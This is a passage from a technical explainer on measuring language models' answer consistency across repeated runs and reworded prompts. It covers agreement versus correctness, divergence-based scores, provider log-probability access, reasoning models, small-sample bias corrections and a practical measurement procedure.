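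A smaller check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 answered more consistently across runs than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. The check used 48 questions with ten runs each, so the difference could be due to chance. Ding also warns that a minority of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make some correct answers look like confident errors.

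### Why shared errors produce agreement

A majority vote corrects independent errors because they tend to fall on different answers. Repeated runs of a model all draw from the same probabilities, so any bias in those probabilities affects every run. As the number of runs grows, the share that match the majority answer approaches the probability of the model's most probable answer. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, about 45 of 50 runs will give it, and adding runs makes it more likely to win the vote.

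Rewording a question exposes an error only if the error depends on the wording. A misconception learned from the training data can produce the same wrong answer under many paraphrases. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% agreement and no more than 30% of runs correct) for everyone who asked. On average only two or three participants asked each question, so this is a limited test of rewording.

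Models from different companies can share errors too. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the shared questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. That is nearly twice the rate expected by chance, given how often each model's wrong answers fell on each letter. Similar training data, common misconceptions and faulty answer keys could all contribute.

Answers can also agree across runs because of the order of the options. Ding ran 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and mini's for only 35%. An answer that looked stable over 50 runs could depend on its position in the list. Only changing the prompt can reveal this, which is a reason to measure agreement across prompts as well as across runs.

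### Paraphrased factual questions in 2023

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues had a more hopeful result in an earlier study, *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2023). They manually created a dataset of paraphrased factual questions and measured whether models' answers to the paraphrases had the same meaning. They then combined this consistency measure with others thought to correlate with accuracy to predict, without an answer key, whether a model would answer correctly. On five models, the predictions were significantly better than the baselines.

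This is compatible with Ding's results, because Rabinovich and colleagues combined consistency with other information, whereas Ding tested how well agreement alone predicts correctness. The questions also differ. A model that hasn't learned a name or date may give a different answer on each run, but it can give the same plausible wrong answer to a hard science question every time.

High agreement also limits what a consistency score can predict. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, models gave the same answer to every wording of most questions. Counting matching answers gives all of those questions the same score, so the score can't be used to tell which ones the model got wrong. Log-likelihoods still differ between those questions, but that alone doesn't mean they would identify the errors.

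Developers now also use agreement to decide which answers to trust and which questions to send to a more expensive model. Ding simulated this on GPQA by sending low-agreement questions to a larger model. The best version got 36% of questions right, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question got 40%. Agreement was more useful for saving computation, since stopping once the runs reached a consensus used 60% fewer runs with no increase in errors.

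### Does a stable answer deserve more trust?

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, argue that an answer is more credible if it stays the same when the context changes. They precede a question with a sentence that is on the same topic but doesn't affect the answer. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sample 30 replies with these additions and 30 without, and measure the distance between the two sets. Their score, C3, is one minus that distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

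They compared C3 with agreement across repeated runs and across paraphrases, using 16 models. The figures below are the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Test | C3 | Repeated runs | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
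| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

C3 had the highest figure on every test, though sometimes by a small margin. On the statistics questions, it beat repeated runs for 12 of the 16 models. Its figures there ranged from 0.49 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.79 for the largest Llama 3.1.

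On all six tests, agreement across paraphrases was a worse sign of correctness than agreement across repeated runs. Wu, Jiang and Aragam suggest that the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning of the question.

Their argument for C3 comes from logic, in which one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. They treat a model as a mixture of views of the world, and each context as a sample from that mixture. If the model gives the same answer in every context, they take that as evidence that its knowledge supports the answer.

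Even if this is right, it shows only that the answer follows from the information in the model, and that information may be false. The paper acknowledges this and reports a cluster of consistently wrong answers among the statistics questions. A sentence about tourists also probably doesn't sample a different view of the world, and may only test how easily the model is distracted.

The formula doesn't fully match the argument either. The argument depends on the answers agreeing across contexts, but C3 pools the replies from all the contexts and compares the pool with the replies to the original prompt. As with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a model that is evenly split between two answers in every context gets a perfect score. A model also gets a perfect score if it is evenly split between A and B on the original prompt but always answers A in half of the contexts and B in the other half.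 The results suggest that such cases were too rare to make C3 useless, but a high score alone doesn't rule them out.

The paper mentions POSIX but does not test it. It describes such measures as requiring access to the model's probabilities and tracking changes in probability rather than in meaning.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No study appears to have tested whether POSIX or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed across prompts, matches human judgement or correctness better than answer agreement does. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) comes closest. It tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on 7,731 facts, such as the country where a person died. For each fact, it used one statement per candidate answer and rescaled the statements' likelihoods into a distribution over the answers. It did this with five templates that word the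 fact differently.

Let $\hat{y}$ be the final answer, $y_i$ the most probable answer under template $i$, and $c_i$ the probability of $y_i$. Two of their measures are

$$C_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}], \qquad C_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}] \, c_i ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The share counts matching answers, while the weighted measure also takes their probabilities into account. The researchers judged both by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the measure and the outcome (1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better.

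The weighted measure had the better Brier score for all 25 models listed:

| Model | Share of matching answers | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.117 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| OPT-125M | 0.273 | 0.130 |

This is some evidence that probabilities add useful information, but the weighted measure also has an advantage because it can never be higher than the share. Lower scores reduce the error when models are overconfident, as most of these were. Suppose all five templates give the same answer with a probability of 0.8. The share is 1 and the weighted measure is 0.8. If the answer is right, their squared errors are 0 and 0.04, and if it is wrong, they are 1 and 0.64. The weighted measure has a lower average error whenever such answers are right less than 90% of the time, even if it is no better at separating right answers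 from wrong ones.

OPT-125M is an example of how much this can matter. Its accuracy averaged about 16% over the templates. If its final answers were also right about 16% of the time, giving each a 16% chance of being right would yield a Brier score of 0.13, the same as the weighted measure's.

The two measures might also compare differently if the final answer were always the majority answer. Kissling and colleagues instead chose the least confident of the five templates' top answers. If four templates gave Iran a probability of 0.9 and one gave Afghanistan 0.4, the final answer would be Afghanistan, with a share of 0.2 and a weighted score of 0.08, though most people would choose Iran.

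A fairer test would use the majority answer and check how well each measure ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, as the C3 study did. It could also include the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the templates, which can be computed from the same log-likelihoods without running the models again.

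## Can the method be used on closed models and on models that reason before answering?

Researchers can compute every log-likelihood measure on open-weight models, but the companies behind the leading closed models now return few token probabilities or none. Models that reason before answering are also harder to measure, because the answer depends on the long text the model writes first. In both cases, the practical substitute is to sample many answers to each prompt and count how often each one occurs. Small samples make a model look less consistent than it is, so the counts need a correction.

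### What the providers return

Programs send requests to a closed model through an interface (API). OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one such API, describes an option to return the log-probability of each token the model writes and of up to 20 alternatives at the same position. It lists no option for scoring an answer that the researcher supplies. The Predicted Outputs feature accepts supplied text, but only to speed up generation.

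According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, don't have this option, so they cannot return log-probabilities.

Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores the log-probability settings and always leaves the log-probability field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The page refers developers to Claude's native API for several other missing features, but not for log-probabilities.

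Google has moved away from returning log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on the company's Vertex AI platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. About a year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newest models returned none. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

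| Model | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token | Can score a supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Yes | Up to 20 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the three above with reasoning on | No | None | No |
| Claude, through the compatible interface | No | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Yes, by a user's report | Up to 20 | No |
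| Gemini 3.X | No, by a forum reply | None | No |
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own computers | Yes | Whole vocabulary | Yes |

Twenty alternatives are enough for pooling and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence if each option is a single token. In Dong's example, a model sorts a comment about a restaurant into one of three classes. It gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214 (a probability of 0.979), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.008) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.004), so a single request returns almost the whole answer distribution.

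POSIX is harder to compute, because it needs the log-likelihood of a response under a prompt that didn't produce it. Without a way to score supplied text, POSIX can be computed only for single-token responses that appear among the alternatives. OpenAI uses −9999.0 as a placeholder for a token outside the top 20. A researcher who mistook one for a real log-probability would add about 333 to the per-token score of a 30-token response. The true probability of a token outside the top 20 is at most 1/21, or about 0.048, because 20 others are at least as probable.

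Access to a model's probabilities can also end without much warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then returned an error. A study that depends on a provider's probabilities may therefore be impossible to repeat. A researcher using an open-weight model can keep the files and score any answer under any prompt years later.

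### What changes when a model reasons

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning text $r$ and then an answer $y$ that depends on it. The probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning texts that the model could have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

There are far too many possible reasoning texts to sum over. Scoring the answer after one of them gives $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given that particular reasoning. The model has usually settled on an answer by the end of the text, so this value is often close to 0 or 1, regardless of the sum over all texts.

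Suppose 70% of the reasoning texts conclude "yes" under one wording and 40% do under another. Suppose also that after any text, the model gives that text's conclusion a probability of 0.99. The probability of "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70 under the first wording and 0.40 under the second, and the divergence between them is 0.06 bits.

A researcher who samples one reasoning text per wording and then scores the answers will never get this number. The divergence will be zero if the two texts reach the same conclusion, which happens 46% of the time, and 0.92 bits if they reach opposite conclusions. Even two runs of the first wording would reach opposite conclusions 42% of the time, so the model would often appear to contradict itself when the prompt had not changed.

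Averaging $P(y \mid x, r)$ over many sampled reasoning texts estimates the sum correctly but is barely more precise than counting the final answers. In the example with 70%, it reduces the standard error by about 2%, because nearly all of the variation comes from which text the model writes. Averaging also requires the full reasoning text, which closed models often hide. Anthropic's compatible interface omits Claude's reasoning, and the native one can return a summary instead of the text the answer depended on.

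With an open-weight model, one can also treat the reasoning and the answer as one long response and compute POSIX on it. However, the index then mainly measures whether another prompt would have led to the same phrasing in the reasoning. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and one token of answer, for example, the answer makes up only about a thousandth of the tokens.

Some models provide token probabilities only when reasoning is turned off, but those probabilities are for answers given without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so a researcher measuring its consistency for ordinary users can't assume that its answers without reasoning are equally stable.

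### Sampling answers instead

The alternative is to send each prompt $M$ times and use the share of replies that give answer $k$ as the estimate $\hat{p}_k$. Scherrer and colleagues did this for the MoralChoice survey, partly because GPT-4 and Claude did not give direct access to token probabilities in 2023. This method needs only the text of the replies. It also averages over reasoning texts, because the model reasons anew in each reply, and it avoids the mismatch between the answer favored by the first token's probabilities and the answer the model writes.

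The standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}_k) = \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{M}} .$$

When an answer's true probability is 0.8, the standard error of its estimated probability is 0.18 with five replies and 0.04 with 100. An answer that appears in none of five replies could still have a probability as high as 0.45 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

Comparing two wordings takes more replies, because both estimates have errors. With 200 replies per wording and probabilities near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, so a true shift of 10 percentage points is two standard errors. A test at the usual 5% level would miss it about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 400 replies per wording.

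OpenAI allows up to 128 replies per request, while Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows one. Researchers also have limited control over sampling. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, which would make the draws less random. They also fix a second setting so that each token comes from the most probable candidates that together hold 99% of the probability. OpenAI tells developers to remove both settings when a model is reasoning, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* supports neither. The sampled frequencies therefore describe the model as the provider runs it, which is the right quantity for studying what users see.

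### Why small samples look inconsistent

A divergence computed from sampled frequencies is too high on average. If a model is evenly split between two answers and a researcher collects five replies per prompt, the replies can't divide evenly, so every prompt will appear to lean towards one answer. Some prompts will appear to lean towards a different answer from the others, even if the wording has no effect.

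The size of this bias follows from the way entropy curves. The estimate $\hat{p}_k$ is right on average, with variance $p_k(1-p_k)/M$. But entropy is a concave function, so errors in either direction lower it on average. The second derivative of $-p \log p$ is $-1/p$, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\hat{P})] - H(P) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(-\frac{1}{p_k}\right) \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{M} = -\frac{K-1}{2M}$$

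in nats, the units of natural logarithms. If all $N$ prompts have the same true distribution, the pool contains $NM$ replies from it, so the entropy of the pool is too low by only $(K-1)/(2NM)$. Since the divergence is the pool's entropy minus the average entropy, its bias is

$$\frac{K-1}{2M} - \frac{K-1}{2NM} = \frac{(K-1)(N-1)}{2NM} .$$

With two answers, six prompts and five replies per prompt, as in the smallest MoralChoice samples, the bias is 0.083 nats, or 0.12 bits. A model that ignored the wording completely would get a consistency score of about 0.88 instead of 1. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the random error but not the bias.

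The formula is an approximation and is least accurate when a rare answer is unlikely to appear in the sample. For the same design, the exact bias is 0.14 bits if the model is split evenly between two answers, 0.13 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0.02 if it is 99 to 1. Small samples therefore penalise uncertain models more than confident ones, which can distort a ranking.

The bias also depends on how a researcher divides a fixed number of replies among wordings. With 600 replies to a two-option question, the bias is 0.004 nats for six wordings with 100 replies each and 0.049 nats for 60 wordings with ten replies each. Using more wordings better represents the ways people ask a question, but it makes correcting the bias more important.

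### Corrections and a shuffled baseline

The simplest correction, based on the Miller-Madow correction for entropy, subtracts the formula's value from the estimated divergence. It subtracts too much when a model is very confident, and it sometimes makes the estimate negative. Researchers should keep the negative values when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

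A researcher comparing two prompts can avoid the bias by estimating the squared difference in probabilities from how often replies match within each prompt and between the two. Two replies per prompt are enough, as long as no reply is compared with itself. Oesterheld's correction for sampling noise serves the same purpose.

A shuffled baseline makes fewer assumptions. The researcher pools all the replies to one question, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the divergence again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much divergence would arise from sampling alone if the wording made no difference.

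Suppose a model answers "yes" in nine of ten replies to one wording and six of ten replies to another. The estimated divergence is 0.09 bits, the same as if the true probabilities of "yes" were 0.90 and 0.60. But randomly shuffling the 20 replies between the two wordings gives an average divergence of 0.04 bits, and 30% of shuffles reach 0.09 or more. The sample therefore doesn't show that the wording mattered. If the counts were 90 and 60 out of 100, a shuffle would almost never produce such a large divergence.

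Reporting the shuffled average alongside the estimated divergence for comparison is better than automatically subtracting it. If a model always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, the estimated divergence is exactly 1 bit with no sampling error, and subtracting the shuffled average would wrongly lower it.

### Identical runs that differ

A model's token probabilities for a fixed prompt can differ between runs, although in theory they are exact and repeatable. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly higher result than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes at once.

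Neither OpenAI nor Google promises identical results when a request is repeated. OpenAI accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed." It has deprecated both the seed setting and the field that shows when its servers' configuration has changed. Google's *GenerationConfig* describes output with a fixed seed as mostly deterministic.

If two tokens are nearly tied in probability, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and all the text that follows may then differ. A long reasoning text has many such near ties, so two runs can reach different answers even without deliberate randomness.

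This variation sets a lower limit on the differences that a researcher can attribute to wording. Neither provider's reference gives a figure for it, and it differs between systems, so researchers have to measure it on their own set-up by scoring the same answer under the same prompt several times. If the log-likelihood per token varies with a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors are roughly normal, the average absolute difference between two identical runs is

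$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s .$$

If $s$ were 0.02, a POSIX index computed on identical prompts would be about 0.023 instead of zero. Using more prompts wouldn't reduce this, because the index averages absolute differences, which can't cancel out. An index of 0.03 across paraphrases would then be little more than numerical noise.

For sampled answers, rounding errors add to the randomness between replies. Changes to the provider's servers are a bigger problem. If a researcher collects all the replies to one wording on Monday and to another on Tuesday, a server update in between could look like an effect of wording. Sending the prompts in random order spreads the effects of such changes across the wordings.

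### A practical procedure

1. **Choose the prompts.** Write at least six wordings that should get the same answer, and read each one for changes of meaning. Keep changes to the template or to the order of the options in separate sets, so that their effects don't mix. Add one exact repeat as a baseline and one change that should reverse the answer.
2. **Choose the score.** For an open-weight model that answers without reasoning, score whole answers, or single labels if the model really begins its replies with them. For a closed model that returns 20 alternatives, use single-token options and record how much probability falls outside them. For a model that reasons or returns no probabilities, sample replies and sort them into answers, with refusals as a category of their own.
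3. **Set the sample size.** To detect a shift of size $d$ between two wordings four times out of five, collect about $16\,p(1-p)/d^2$ replies to each. Near an even split, that is 400 for a shift of 10 percentage points and 45 for a shift of 30. If only the average over many questions matters, a few replies per prompt can be enough, provided that the measure corrects for bias.
4. **Run everything under the same settings.** Mix the wordings in random order, and record the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the temperature.
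5. **Compute the baselines.** Shuffle sampled replies within each question. For log-likelihoods, measure the difference between identical runs. Then compare the effect of rewording with both the exact repeat and the change that should reverse the answer.
6. **Report more than one number.** Publish the prompts, the number of replies, the most common answer to each wording and the rate of refusals. Give the divergence with its units and its baseline, and put the average entropy beside it so that readers can tell a steady opinion from steady indecision.
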